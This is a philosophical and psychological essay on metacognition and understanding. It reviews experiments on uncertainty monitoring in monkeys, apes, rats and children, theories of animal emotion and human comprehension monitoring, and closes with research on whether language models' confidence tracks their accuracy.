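*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes an experiment in which Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace had monkeys judge their answers after giving them. A monkey saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After touching a picture, it chose between two icons. One brought a large reward if the answer was right and nothing if it was wrong, while the other brought a small reward either way. The monkeys chose the riskier icon more often after correct answers than after errors.

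Chimpanzees showed similar behavior in an experiment by Michael Beran and colleagues. They answered a memory question at a computer and then had to walk to another spot to collect any food, which they lost if they arrived late. They set off before getting feedback more often when they had answered correctly. Capuchins did this too, but less precisely. When Suda-King and colleagues let orangutans and gorillas choose, before a test for two grapes, to take one guaranteed grape instead, only one animal in each experiment used the option properly. The apes as a group did better when they could see the test cups and the guaranteed grape at the same time, so response competition may explain part of their success.

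Researchers have also varied the reward. Call (2010), in *Do apes know that they could be wrong*, tested seven gorillas, eight chimpanzees, four bonobos and seven orangutans. The apes were more likely to look into a tube when the reward was better, even though they had seen where the food went and usually remembered. If looking were only a default, a better reward should have made them grab a tube sooner and look less. This resembles a person checking for her passport again on the way to the airport, but Subias and colleagues caution that an ape may simply enjoy looking at good food.

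Carruthers and Williams accept that the chimpanzees who walked to the food were not just responding by default, but deny that the animals were judging their own knowledge. In their view, a chimpanzee needs only to judge that the picture it has just touched was on the screen earlier, which is a judgment about the picture even though it relies on memory.

### Risk and curiosity

Carruthers and Williams think that monkeys skip hard questions because they expect answering to turn out badly. When people decide without talking to themselves, they imagine the outcome of each option and choose the one that feels best. A monkey that cannot tell whether there are many dots or few will foresee a boring time-out whichever answer it gives, so skipping looks better. The monkey may skip because it is uncertain, without being aware of its uncertainty.

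This account led to a prediction about capuchins, which rarely skipped hard questions in the early experiments. Carruthers and the philosopher Brendan Ritchie suggested in 2012 that they might simply mind risk less than macaques do. With two possible answers, a capuchin that guesses wins half the time. Beran and colleagues later raised the number of options to six, so a guess would succeed less than 20% of the time, and the capuchins began to skip the hard questions.

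The rewards Crystal and Foote used also fit the account. A rat that guessed had a 50% chance of six pellets, or three on average, the same number it got for declining. So even a rat with no idea of the answer gained nothing by declining, except perhaps some time. Its choice between the sure three pellets and the gamble depended on its attitude to risk.

Carruthers and Williams also report a test of Carruthers's prediction that people who are poor at representing mental states would still decline the right questions. Together with Toby Nicholson and other colleagues, they gave autistic and non-autistic adults a task like the monkeys' and asked for spoken ratings of confidence. The autistic group did as well as the non-autistic group on the monkeys' task but gave less accurate ratings. Performance on the two tasks was almost uncorrelated in both groups, and only the accuracy of the ratings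 was related to how well people understood other minds.

This near-zero correlation is good evidence that the monkeys' task doesn't require the abilities people use when they talk about their own confidence, but it could also arise because scores on one of the tasks are unstable. Carruthers and Williams admit that there could be two separate kinds of metacognition. They see little reason to believe this, though it is roughly what Proust's account of procedural metacognition would predict.

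The risk account also does not explain how the monkey estimates the risk. Hampton's monkeys could not see the test images when they decided whether to take the test, and his control tests ruled out many outside cues, so their estimate of risk probably depended on the state of the memory. A critic could argue that the estimate varies with the memory without being about it. The experiments don't settle this, because the monkeys would decline the same tests either way.

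Carruthers and Williams explain information-seeking as the result of curiosity, an emotion whose content is a question, such as *where the food is*, and which motivates the animal until it finds an answer. On their account, an ape that did not see the food being hidden is curious and so looks through the tubes. The ape's ignorance triggers the question, but the question is about the food rather than the ape's own knowledge.

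Animals seem to want answers. Pigeons and monkeys will give up part of a reward to find out a few seconds early whether it is coming, even though they can't use the information. Babies also investigate surprising objects in ways that fit what surprised them. A ten-month-old who has seen a toy appear to pass through a solid wall will bang it on a surface, while one who has seen it hang in the air will drop it. These infants may be asking themselves something about the toy, but nothing they do suggests that they are checking their memory or eyesight.

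Curiosity also explains what apes did when researchers made it harder to look into the tubes. The apes mostly stopped looking if they had seen the food being hidden, but kept looking if they hadn't. Subias and colleagues think this is evidence against a fixed habit of searching. It is still consistent with curiosity, since an ape that knows where the food is has nothing left to find out. Capuchins looked less in both cases, perhaps because they tend to try everything quickly.

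Nobody seems to have tested the curiosity account directly. Carruthers and Williams suggest asking people to seek information while judging their own confidence. If seeking information is metacognitive, the two tasks should interfere with each other more than two equally demanding tasks of different kinds would. Their later view, that curiosity involves marking something as unknown, is a little closer to that of the researchers they criticized.

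### Being uncertain and knowing it

Josef Perner distinguishes between being in a state and knowing that one is in it. A man can be in a bad mood all morning, and snap at his children because of it, without realizing he is in a bad mood until someone tells him. Similarly, a monkey that skips a hard question may do so because it is uncertain or because it knows that it is uncertain. It would skip the same questions in either case, so skipping the right ones cannot show whether it knows that it is uncertain.

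Some researchers have hoped that studying the brain would help settle the question. When experimenters disrupted the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the front of the brain, monkeys answered questions as accurately as before but became worse at judging their answers. Temporarily switching off other parts of the frontal cortex had a similar effect on judgments about memory. In one of the studies, by Cai and colleagues, monkeys began to use their own reaction times as a cue to their accuracy only when the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was disrupted, so they apparently had a better cue when it was working normally.

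Subias and colleagues argue that these monkeys were in a state of knowing but behaved as if they weren't, which supports procedural metacognition in macaques. The finding is evidence against the view that taking the right tests is just part of having a memory, since the monkeys still had the memory. A further process must assess the memory, or at least the chances of success. But the monkeys might also be in the state this process produces without knowing that they are, so Perner's question applies to the assessment too.

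Hampton (2019) concludes that some monkey metacognition seems to rest on introspection of private mental states. He calls a state private if it is available only to the animal, as a memory is, and a cue public if anyone could see it, as with hesitation. Three chimpanzees waved their hands between the options on a touchscreen more as problems got harder. By Hampton's standard, an animal that used its own waving to decide would not be introspecting, because anyone could see the waving. The standard is useful for experiments, but hunger is also private, and an animal can eat because it is hungry without thinking about its hunger.

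Monkeys also misjudge themselves in ways that resemble human errors. Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues gave monkeys a matching task with high- and low-contrast images. Contrast affected how confidently the monkeys bet but not how accurately they answered, so their bets did not depend only on whether they remembered the image. Like Koriat's human subjects, they seem to have used the image's clarity as a cue to how well they would do. The illusion suggests that monkeys and people share a mechanism for confidence, though a mechanism for estimating risk could produce the same error.

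The most suggestive results come from chimpanzees that looked again after seeing conflicting evidence. Cathal O'Madagain and colleagues let chimpanzees and children choose between a box holding a large reward and a box holding a small one. Then they turned the boxes to show the rewards through different windows, where lenses could make the smaller reward look larger. When the second view conflicted with the first, chimpanzees and five-year-olds often peeked in from the top before choosing again, but three-year-olds did not.

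Like the infants who expected two toys, the chimpanzees may have been thinking only about the objects, in this case about which reward was bigger, rather than wondering whether they had been wrong. The evidence that they wondered this would be stronger if chimpanzees that had discovered the lenses then rechecked other choices they had made through the same windows, where no second view had given them reason for doubt.

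O'Madagain's group also let a partner see the contents and point to a box. When the partner disagreed with their first choice, children of both ages tended to check, while chimpanzees ignored the disagreement. So the three-year-olds responded to another person's opinion but not to their own conflicting views. This fits Davidson's suggestion that people get the idea of error from dealing with each other, but the chimpanzees' success with the lenses shows that an animal can revise a choice without that kind of help.

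### Whether animals feel emotions

On some theories, a creature that cannot represent its own states also lacks emotions. In *A Higher-Order Theory of Emotional Consciousness* (2017), the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown separate fear from the brain's defenses against threats. Circuits that include the amygdala detect danger, make an animal freeze and speed up its heart. LeDoux and Brown think that these circuits work unconsciously, and that a person feels fear only when more general networks in the cortex represent her as being in danger, which requires some representation of herself.

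The evidence for separating defensive reactions from the feeling of fear is fairly strong. Threatening pictures can produce bodily reactions in people who don't report seeing them or feeling afraid. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported that three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain had panicked after breathing air rich in carbon dioxide. So freezing in a rat is weaker evidence of fear than it looks. But none of this shows that fear requires thinking about oneself. An experienced climber may know she is in danger and not be afraid. LeDoux and Brown can reply that the climber's representation leaves out the racing heart and the other effects of the defensive circuits. In that case those effects seem to be a large part of what makes the state feel like fear, and a rat has them too.

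The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett has a similar doubt about animals, but for different reasons. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), she argues that the brain constructs emotions by applying concepts to sensations from the body. A tight stomach may become anxiety before an exam or hunger before lunch. Instances of anger vary so much, from shouting to icy politeness, that only a concept groups them together. People learn these concepts from others, largely through words. Barrett doubts that dogs have such concepts, so she doubts that a growling dog is angry. She does think dogs have affect, meaning feelings that vary in pleasantness and intensity.

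If Barrett is right, many animals have feelings but no emotions. LeDoux and Brown's theory also casts doubt on whether they feel fear. If all conscious states require higher-order representation, an animal without it would not feel anything.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch replies to Barrett in *Emotionless Animals?* (2024). He accepts that animals are unlikely to have abstract concepts of emotion based on social expectations, but suggests that emotion concepts need not be so abstract. People recognize the smell of coffee even though their experiences of it may share no single sensory feature, and an animal might group experiences of danger in a similar way. Birch adds that even if animals had no emotions, experiences that feel good or bad would be enough to make their interests matter morally. This second point seems right even if one accepts Barrett's theory, because a dog with a broken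 leg does not need the concept of misery for its pain to be bad.

Other researchers avoid arguing over the word "emotion" by studying its components separately. In *A Framework for Studying Emotions across Species* (2014), David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs propose looking for features such as whether a state varies in intensity, is positive or negative, outlasts its cause and affects many kinds of behavior. They deliberately leave conscious feeling out of the definition. Fruit flies show some of these features. In a study by William Gibson and colleagues, hungry flies left their food when a shadow repeatedly passed overhead, and they took longer to return the more often it had passed.

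Mood-like states can also affect how an animal interprets the world. Emma Harding and colleagues trained rats to press a lever after one tone to get food, and not to press it after another tone to avoid an unpleasant noise. Rats living in unpredictable conditions were slower and less likely to press when they heard an ambiguous tone close to the one for food. Anxious or depressed people also tend to expect the worst. The rats' state evidently affected their judgment, but the result doesn't show whether they felt anything, just as the shadow experiment doesn't show whether flies do.

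*Blindsight in Monkeys* (1995), a study by Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig, bears more directly on consciousness. They tested three monkeys that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side. The monkeys could reach accurately for lights in the affected half of their visual field, but when they could also press a panel that meant "no light", they pressed it for those same lights. People with blindsight behave in much the same way, which suggests that monkeys normally see consciously. However, the monkeys used the panel to report on the light rather than on their own seeing, so the experiment does not show that they can think about their experiences.

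Whether a lack of self-representation counts against feeling therefore depends on which theory of consciousness is right. If Rosenthal is right, an animal that never represents itself as being in pain has no conscious pain, though he might allow that very simple higher-order thoughts are enough. Lau's theory requires only a mechanism that sorts signals about the world from noise, which an animal could have without any concept of a mind. Theories that place consciousness in sensory areas require neither self-representation nor such a mechanism. Since the evidence about human brains has not established any higher-order theory, an animal's failure to show that it knows it is uncertain is very weak evidence that it feels nothing.

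### Competence without self-knowledge

The animal evidence creates a dilemma for Davidson about understanding. If researchers who find metacognition in monkeys are right, and the monkeys represent their own memories and doubts, then self-representation doesn't require language. If Carruthers and Williams are right, and the monkeys represent only pictures, food and risks, then animals that don't represent their own states can still imagine the outcomes of different actions, ask questions about where things are and search until they have the answers. Carruthers and Williams accept that animals make flexible decisions of this kind, and deny only that this is metacognitive.

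The tubes task gives a small example of such flexibility. When Call and Carpenter's apes looked into one of two tubes and found it empty, they chose the other without looking on about 27% of these trials. To do this, they had to combine what they saw with the fact that the food was in one of the two tubes, which is a fact about the tubes rather than about their own knowledge. They rarely managed it with more tubes, and Subias and colleagues suggest that apes may find it too demanding to reason by exclusion and monitor their knowledge at the same time. If so, an ape may be better at working out where the food must be than at recognizing that it has worked this out.

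The contrast is clearer in capuchins. They are poor at skipping questions and often look into tubes when they don't need to, but wild capuchins in Brazil use stones to crack palm nuts. Elisabetta Visalberghi and colleagues (2009) offered them stones that differed in weight and hardness, including artificial ones whose size was a misleading guide to their weight. The monkeys generally chose stones that would work, and often tapped or lifted the misleading ones first. They were a different species from the capuchins psychologists usually test, and tests with dots may underestimate both species. Still, on any account that treats understanding as an ability, a monkey understands something about hammers if it gathers the evidence it needs to pick a small heavy stone over a large light one.

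Davidson could deny that this is understanding, because judging that the stone is heavy, in his sense, requires knowing that this could be false, and the capuchin does not know that. This would protect his view, but he would need an independent reason to deny that behavior shows understanding when it meets the ordinary tests. The capuchin's limits do show what richer self-representation might add. A capuchin that chose a bad stone can try another, but as far as anyone knows, it cannot wonder whether it has repeatedly judged stones badly.

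Someone might still defend the much weaker claim that flexible learning requires some signal of how well the creature is doing. The evidence from rats, monkeys and apes is consistent with this, and reward prediction errors may be enough to provide that signal. But this requirement would exclude very few animals that learn, and we could not use it to identify which of them understand what they have learned.

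## How well people judge their own understanding

Unlike a capuchin that picks the right hammer, people can report on their own understanding, and they clearly understand at least some of what they read and use. Psychologists can therefore compare what people think they understand with what they actually understand.

### Judging how well one has understood a text

Metacomprehension is the monitoring of one's own comprehension, usually of a text. Wiley, George and Griffin (2025), in *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, used the standard method with students who had never taken a college course in geoscience. The students read six textbook excerpts, on subjects such as coal and caves, and after each one predicted how many questions they would get right on a five-question quiz. They then took all six quizzes. The questions required inferences,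 so remembering the words was not enough. For example, students had to identify the weather in which anchovies would do best. The excerpt on El Niño never mentioned anchovies, but students could work out the answer by combining its information on ocean currents, water temperature, air pressure and rain.

On average, the students expected to get about half the questions right and got 38%. They were overconfident, but the main measure in this research is relative accuracy, which is resolution applied to whole texts, or how well a reader can tell which ones she understood best. Researchers compute it separately for each reader. Suppose one student reads five texts, with these results:

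| Text | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 5 | 3 |
| Waves | 4 | 5 |
| Caves | 3 | 1 |
| Mountains | 2 | 4 |
| Weathering | 1 | 2 |

Five texts make ten pairs. The pair of waves and caves is concordant, because the student expected to do better on waves and did. The pair of coal and waves is discordant, because she expected to do better on coal and did worse. Six of the ten pairs are concordant and four are discordant. A common measure of relative accuracy is gamma, for which Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, give the formula:

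gamma = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) ÷ (concordant pairs + discordant pairs) = (6 − 4) ÷ (6 + 4) = 0.2

Gamma runs from −1 to 1, and a reader who guesses averages 0. Pearson's correlation, which also accounts for how far apart the scores are, is 0.3 for the same student. She predicted 15 correct answers in total and got 15, so she was not overconfident, but she could tell which of two texts she understood better only six times out of ten.

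Real readers are about as accurate as this student. Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), in *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, combined results from 145 groups of learners in 94 studies and found an average correlation of 0.24. If that is a gamma correlation, a typical reader picks the better-understood text 62% of the time. Wiley's students averaged 0.19, although the researchers had told them what kind of questions to expect and let them practice. The task may have been harder because the excerpts were similar. Hildenbrand, Sarmento and colleagues found in *Conceptual Overlap Among Texts Impedes Comprehension Monitoring* (2024) that accuracy was lower when the texts overlapped in content. Chadwick (2023) reports in *Metacomprehension Accuracy of Health-Related Information* that accuracy also differs greatly between people.

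The correlation may be weak partly because of the tests. A quiz of five multiple-choice questions is a rough measure of understanding, and lucky guesses will lower the correlation even for readers who judge their own understanding well. *Metacomprehension*, a review of the research, argues that the usual method may lower accuracy and that people can do much better under another one. The effect of noise in the scores is hard to estimate, but if it made up half the variation in a reader's scores, a measured correlation of 0.24 would correspond to a true one of about 0.34, which is still low.

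### What makes these judgments better

Readers' judgments of their own understanding improve most strikingly when they first write a short summary or a list of keywords some time after reading. *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* reports that delayed keywords raised adults' average gamma from 0.27 to about 0.70. Children's judgments had shown a gamma of zero or less without such a prompt, and sixth-graders reached about 0.40 with one.

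The usual explanation is that readers judge by cues, as they do when they feel that they know an answer. Just after reading, they remember many details, which makes the text seem well understood even if they haven't grasped how its parts fit together. The details soon fade, so a reader who writes a summary later has to reconstruct the main ideas and finds out how well she can. Writing the summary immediately helps much less. Waiting without writing doesn't seem to help. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, found that Chinese students judged their comprehension less accurately after an interval than without one.

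Sketching has a similar effect to summarizing. Wiley's team asked half the students to draw the processes in each excerpt as they read, and these students judged their understanding more accurately than the rest. Afterwards, the students said what they had based their predictions on. The average correlation was 0.25 for those who mentioned how well they could explain the topic or connect its ideas, and 0.11 for those who mentioned things like how interesting or familiar it was.

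Some readers also judge their understanding by the wrong standard. Students often take "understanding" a text to mean remembering what it says. In experiments by Thomas Griffin and colleagues, students who learned that the test would require inferences predicted their performance more accurately, even if they learned this only after they had finished reading. Evidently they already had some information about how well they understood the text but had not been using it.

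Sketching also raised quiz scores, but better self-evaluation doesn't always come with better understanding. Writing summaries or keywords after a delay can make readers much better at judging how well they understand a text, with no detectable effect on how well they understand it.

Hu and colleagues combined 43 experiments in which 2,406 people studied items such as word pairs, predicted which they would recall, and then tried to recall them. People who recalled more were slightly worse at predicting which items they would recall (correlation −0.10). The best learners recalled many items they had expected to forget. Recalling word pairs takes little understanding, so this result doesn't show that people who understand texts well are poor judges of their own comprehension.

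### The illusion of explanatory depth

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied a larger and more systematic error in 2002. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as a zipper and a can opener. Next they wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, trying to leave no causal gaps. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again.

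People rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who has used zippers for thirty years can picture one and work it easily, but may never have had to explain how the slider makes the teeth lock.

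Later researchers have found the illusion in children and in experts. In 2006, Rebecca Lawson asked people to show where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go, and many, including some regular cyclists, designed bicycles that could not work. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that after people tried to explain how a political policy would work, they rated their understanding of it lower and held less extreme views about it. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments in 2021, participants again lowered their ratings, but their views did not become more moderate.

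A possible statistical explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* points out that it accounts for some of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overestimate themselves. Regression to the mean is unlikely to account for most of the drop that Rozenblit and Keil found, because it would not explain why ratings fell more for mechanisms than for facts and stories.

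A better objection is that people may give the first rating with a different kind of understanding in mind. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. The question "How does this work?" is ambiguous in the same way, since someone who asks it while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions rather than an explanation of radio waves. Someone who rates her understanding of a zipper at six may therefore be right if she means that she knows how to use it. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* treats the mistake as an inference in which people assume they understand the mechanism beneath a phenomenon because they understand what they can observe.

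These two accounts differ over whether the first rating is false or answers a different question, but both imply that people do not check how deeply they understand something before they rate their understanding, and that they find out by trying to explain it. Thinking about how a zipper works leads them to a lower rating, which is a fairly good self-evaluation.

### Reasons people give for their choices

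People are also often wrong about why they make their choices, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977). In the stockings experiment, which Kornblith uses to argue against reflection, 40% of the shoppers chose the rightmost of the four pairs and 12% chose the leftmost, although they said they were judging quality.

Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier that has more to do with understanding. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When someone was stuck, Maier brushed against a cord as he walked past and set it swinging. Within 45 seconds, the participant typically tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other. When asked how they had thought of this, most participants didn't mention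 Maier's hint. One, a professor of psychology, described picturing monkeys swinging through trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third said the hint had helped.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and instead name whatever cause seems plausible. As evidence, they reported that people who had only read about an experiment tended to name the same causes as those who had taken part in it.

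Critics have questioned how much these results show. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that each participant was in only one condition, and so could not make the comparison with other conditions that the experimenters were making. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report thoughts they are attending to, as when they think aloud while solving a problem, but have to guess when asked later about a cause they never noticed. Ben Newell and David Shanks reexamined the stocking study in 2014. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and compared each with the last, slightly preferring whichever they saw most recently. If so, they did choose by apparent quality, as they said, and position affected their choice only through the order in which they inspected the pairs.

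Help with remembering can also make people's reports more accurate. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues had shown that if an experimenter secretly hands people the photograph they rejected, they usually fail to notice and explain why they chose it. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the trick in 2013, but first had an interviewer guide some participants through a detailed description of how they had made their choice. These participants noticed the switch 80% of the time. *Thinking About Thinking* (2026), which reviews 108 more recent studies, supports the conclusion that people are rarely completely unaware of how they reach decisions, but that what they believe about it may be inaccurate or incomplete.

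Even the original conclusion would be only limited evidence against the idea that understanding involves self-evaluation, because a person can understand why a solution works, and know that she understands it, without knowing what made her think of it. The professor who remembered monkeys was probably wrong about where his idea came from, but he knew that a swinging cord would come within reach.

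### Aphasia and early childhood

Wernicke's aphasia usually follows a stroke that damages the back of the left temporal lobe. People with this condition speak fluently, with normal rhythm and intonation, but many of their words are wrong or invented, and they have great trouble understanding what others say. Some seem not to notice that anything is wrong with their speech, and become puzzled or irritated when listeners can't follow it. They have mainly lost their understanding of language, and many can still recognize their friends and use household objects sensibly.

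This is perhaps the clearest human example of production without understanding. It is less useful as evidence that understanding and self-evaluation can occur separately, because both have failed in these speakers. The two failures may have the same cause, since someone who cannot tell what words mean will have trouble hearing that her own are wrong. But poor comprehension cannot be the whole explanation. In 1994, Lynn Maher, Leslie Rothi and Kenneth Heilman described a man who was unaware of his speech errors although he understood speech relatively well. His case suggests that a person can understand language while failing to monitor what he says, though he may have monitored other things.

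Young children can have skills that they cannot accurately explain, as the four-year-olds who balanced blocks by feel did. In another example, Jean Piaget had children whirl a ball on a string and let go so that it flew into a box. Children of about five could learn to do this, which requires letting go when the ball is off to one side, so that its path at that moment points toward the box. But they said that they let go when the ball was directly in front of the box, and most did not describe their own action correctly until several years later. Whether they understood anything about the ball's motion depends on whether understanding includes this kind of know-how.

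The children may still have monitored their performance without needing words. Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, adapted the animal tests for 17 children with an average age of about four and a half. A child saw a present in one of 20 shades from blue to pink, and had to give it to a boy mouse if it was more blue or a girl mouse if it was more pink. The child could also pass it to a helper, who would deliver it correctly. Children asked for help most often with the shades in the middle, where they also made the most mistakes. They got a sticker for every five presents, whether or not they sorted them correctly, so the stickers did not reward asking for help.

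Beran and colleagues conclude that the children monitored their own uncertainty at an age when children often fail tests that require them to describe it. The children could instead have followed the rule "give purplish presents to the helper", just as the dolphin might have learned to skip certain tones. Either way, a child's failure to rate or explain her success is weak evidence that she cannot evaluate it. The low correlations for children's reading have to be interpreted with the same caution, because sixth-graders judged their comprehension much better when they had a list of keywords to base their judgments on.

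### What a defender of self-evaluation can keep

Someone who thinks that understanding requires self-evaluation can reply that metacomprehension experiments require unusually fine distinctions. The reader must rank texts that are all in a language she knows and that she has understood to some extent. If the student in the example also gets a text in Finnish, a language she doesn't know at all, she predicts a score of 0. The quiz is also in Finnish and has no options to guess from, so she scores 0. The new text adds five concordant pairs, and gamma rises from 0.2 to (11 − 4) ÷ 15, or 0.47, although her judgment of the other five texts is no better than before. A reader can therefore rank similar texts poorly and still be very good at telling whether she understands a text or doesn't understand it at all.

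The defender can add that understanding requires only some ability to correct oneself, not constant tracking of how well one understands. People showed this ability in most of these experiments. They lowered their ratings of their own understanding when they could not explain a zipper, and judged their understanding of texts more accurately after trying to summarize them. It would be strange to say that a man understands how locks work if no failed explanation, broken lock or objection from a locksmith could change his mind about them.

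This reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot. Zagzebski's claim that understanding is transparent to the person who has it fits the evidence badly. The student in the example did well on mountains after expecting to do poorly, and real readers often make this kind of mistake. She could reply, as she could about the anxious student, that ability is not yet understanding, but that reply is no stronger here. The illusion of explanatory depth also shows that people can feel sure they understand something when they don't.

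The evidence weakens the claim that self-evaluation is a sign of understanding, but does not refute it. If a typical reader says that she understood one text better than another, the odds that she is right are about 1.6 to 1. If she makes the judgment after writing a delayed summary, a gamma of 0.70 implies odds of more than 5 to 1. How far to trust a person's report of understanding therefore depends on what she did to check it, and a report made without checking deserves little trust.

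It may also be that understanding makes self-evaluation possible, rather than the reverse. *How sure am I?* describes a theory that readers who fail to form a coherent picture of a text lack the internal feedback they need to notice the failure. A student who has grasped how caves form will notice a sentence that doesn't fit, while one who has only memorized facts may see nothing wrong with it. If this is right, good self-evaluation would often accompany understanding, even if self-evaluation contributed nothing to that understanding.

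These experiments do not refute the claim that understanding requires some capacity for self-correction, mainly because they were not designed to test it. Ordinary readers all have this capacity, so a study of how well they use it cannot show what would happen without it. To refute the claim, psychologists would have to find a person who understands a subject but can never notice or correct a mistake about it. Even if no such person exists, self-correction need not involve thinking about one's own mind. A reader who rereads a paragraph about caves because it makes no sense may be wondering only how water could dissolve rock.

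## Whether language models can judge what they understand

Language models learn from text in which people often describe their own minds, so a model's statements about its own understanding are weak evidence. Ackerman (2025) points out in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* that developers also reward models for replies that sound plausible and pleasing. Researchers have learned more by checking whether a model is more confident when its answers are correct, or by setting tasks it can do well only by using information about its own reliability.

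### Calibration and abstention

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, so researchers can measure its confidence in an answer without asking how confident it is. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) tested T5, BART and GPT-2 on question answering and found that their probabilities were badly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the answers were correct.

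In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic tested models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities the largest models gave to the letters roughly matched how often those letters were right. This match, called calibration, improved with model size and when the prompt included solved examples. It got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

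Kadavath's group also had models write an answer and then judge whether it was true. The probability of "True" separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and did so better if the model first saw several of its other attempts at the question. The model had no way to distinguish its own text from text supplied by someone else, as Kadavath and colleagues note, so its judgment was still about the world rather than about itself.

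To study self-knowledge more directly, Kadavath's group trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, before any answer was proposed. Models trained on trivia questions could also predict, to some extent, which mathematics and coding problems they would solve, although their probabilities were no longer well calibrated. The predictions became more confident when the prompt included a helpful document. A model could do all this by estimating how hard a question is for anyone. The group partly addressed this possibility by comparing two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

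Four years later, the evidence is mixed. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a July 2026 review by Liu, Gani and colleagues, concludes that models' confidence is generally a weak to moderate guide to which of their answers are right. It describes work by Cash and colleagues, who found that models were overconfident on several tasks and, unlike people, were poor at lowering their confidence after doing badly. Models have sometimes judged their own accuracy better than people did, for instance when predicting American football results, but those experiments used fewer than fifty examples.

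How informative a model's confidence is depends heavily on how the model expresses it. Dai found that when leading models, including GPT-5.2, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, more than three quarters of the ratings fell on just three values. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. Liu and colleagues also compare ratios of meta-d′ to d′, which measure how much of the available evidence is reflected in a model's confidence. The ratios were about 0.85 to 1.05 when Wang and colleagues took confidence from token probabilities, and about 0.62 to 0.92 when Dai used the models' own ratings. The two studies tested different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models have better information about their reliability than their ratings convey. Similarly, the three-year-olds' gaze was a better guide to their memory than the smiley faces they chose.

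Cacioli found that models with similar accuracy and calibration can still differ widely in how efficiently their confidence picks out their errors. This difference matters most when a model has to decide whether to answer. Liu and colleagues report conflicting findings on whether models recognize the limits of their knowledge. The negative findings they list include results from MetaMedQA, a test that mixes ordinary medical questions with malformed ones and questions about conditions that do not exist. Barkan and colleagues found that leading models predict their success at a task better than chance, but that their predictions do not improve as they work through it, and that models trained to reason at length before answering predict no better than others. Even when a model has useful information about its chances, it often fails to change its strategy.

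### Games that reward a model for using its confidence

Ackerman took his method from the animal experiments. In his Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate, aiming to get the team as many right answers as possible. The prompt includes an earlier round of play, which shows how reliable the teammate is. Ackerman had already recorded which questions each model got right on its own. A model that can use its own confidence should answer those questions and pass the others to the teammate.

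Ackerman tested models that companies released between early 2024 and August 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The models answered 447 graduate-level science questions and 500 factual ones, each in multiple-choice and short-answer versions. A model could do well simply by passing on questions that looked difficult, so Ackerman statistically removed the effects of features such as a question's subject, its length and, for the science questions, how hard people had rated it. The remaining correlation between having answered a question correctly beforehand and later choosing to answer it was often above zero, but never higher than 0.3. Few models showed a positive correlation on all four sets of questions, and newer models generally did better.

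Past success is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can be confidently wrong. For the multiple-choice questions, Ackerman could also use entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options. If pᵢ is the probability of option i, then

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A model that assigns a 25% probability to each of four options has an entropy of 2 bits, while one that assigns 97% to one option and 1% to each of the others has an entropy of about 0.24 bits. The correlation between entropy before the game and delegation reached almost 0.5. The models apparently had some internal signal of uncertainty, and some of them used it.

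A model might also delegate only because it has no strong tendency toward any answer, as a monkey might skip a question. Ackerman found that models could still succeed when the only possible outputs were "answer" and "delegate", which makes this explanation less likely.

The models used the signal badly. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the team more accurate than its better member alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Nearly 30% of the question features that significantly predicted delegation were found in questions the models tended to get right. For example, several models were more likely to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on these. Some models hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Ackerman thinks this may explain GPT-5's weak result. If so, a low score may reflect a trained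 reluctance to delegate rather than a missing signal.

His Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate what it would answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, without its answer, and Ackerman tells it, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To avoid repeating itself, it has to work out what it probably answered. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so he also gave them a neutral version, in which their earlier response had been "lost in transmission". The score compares the two:

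score = (rate of change in the game − rate of change in the neutral version) ÷ (100% − rate of change in the neutral version)

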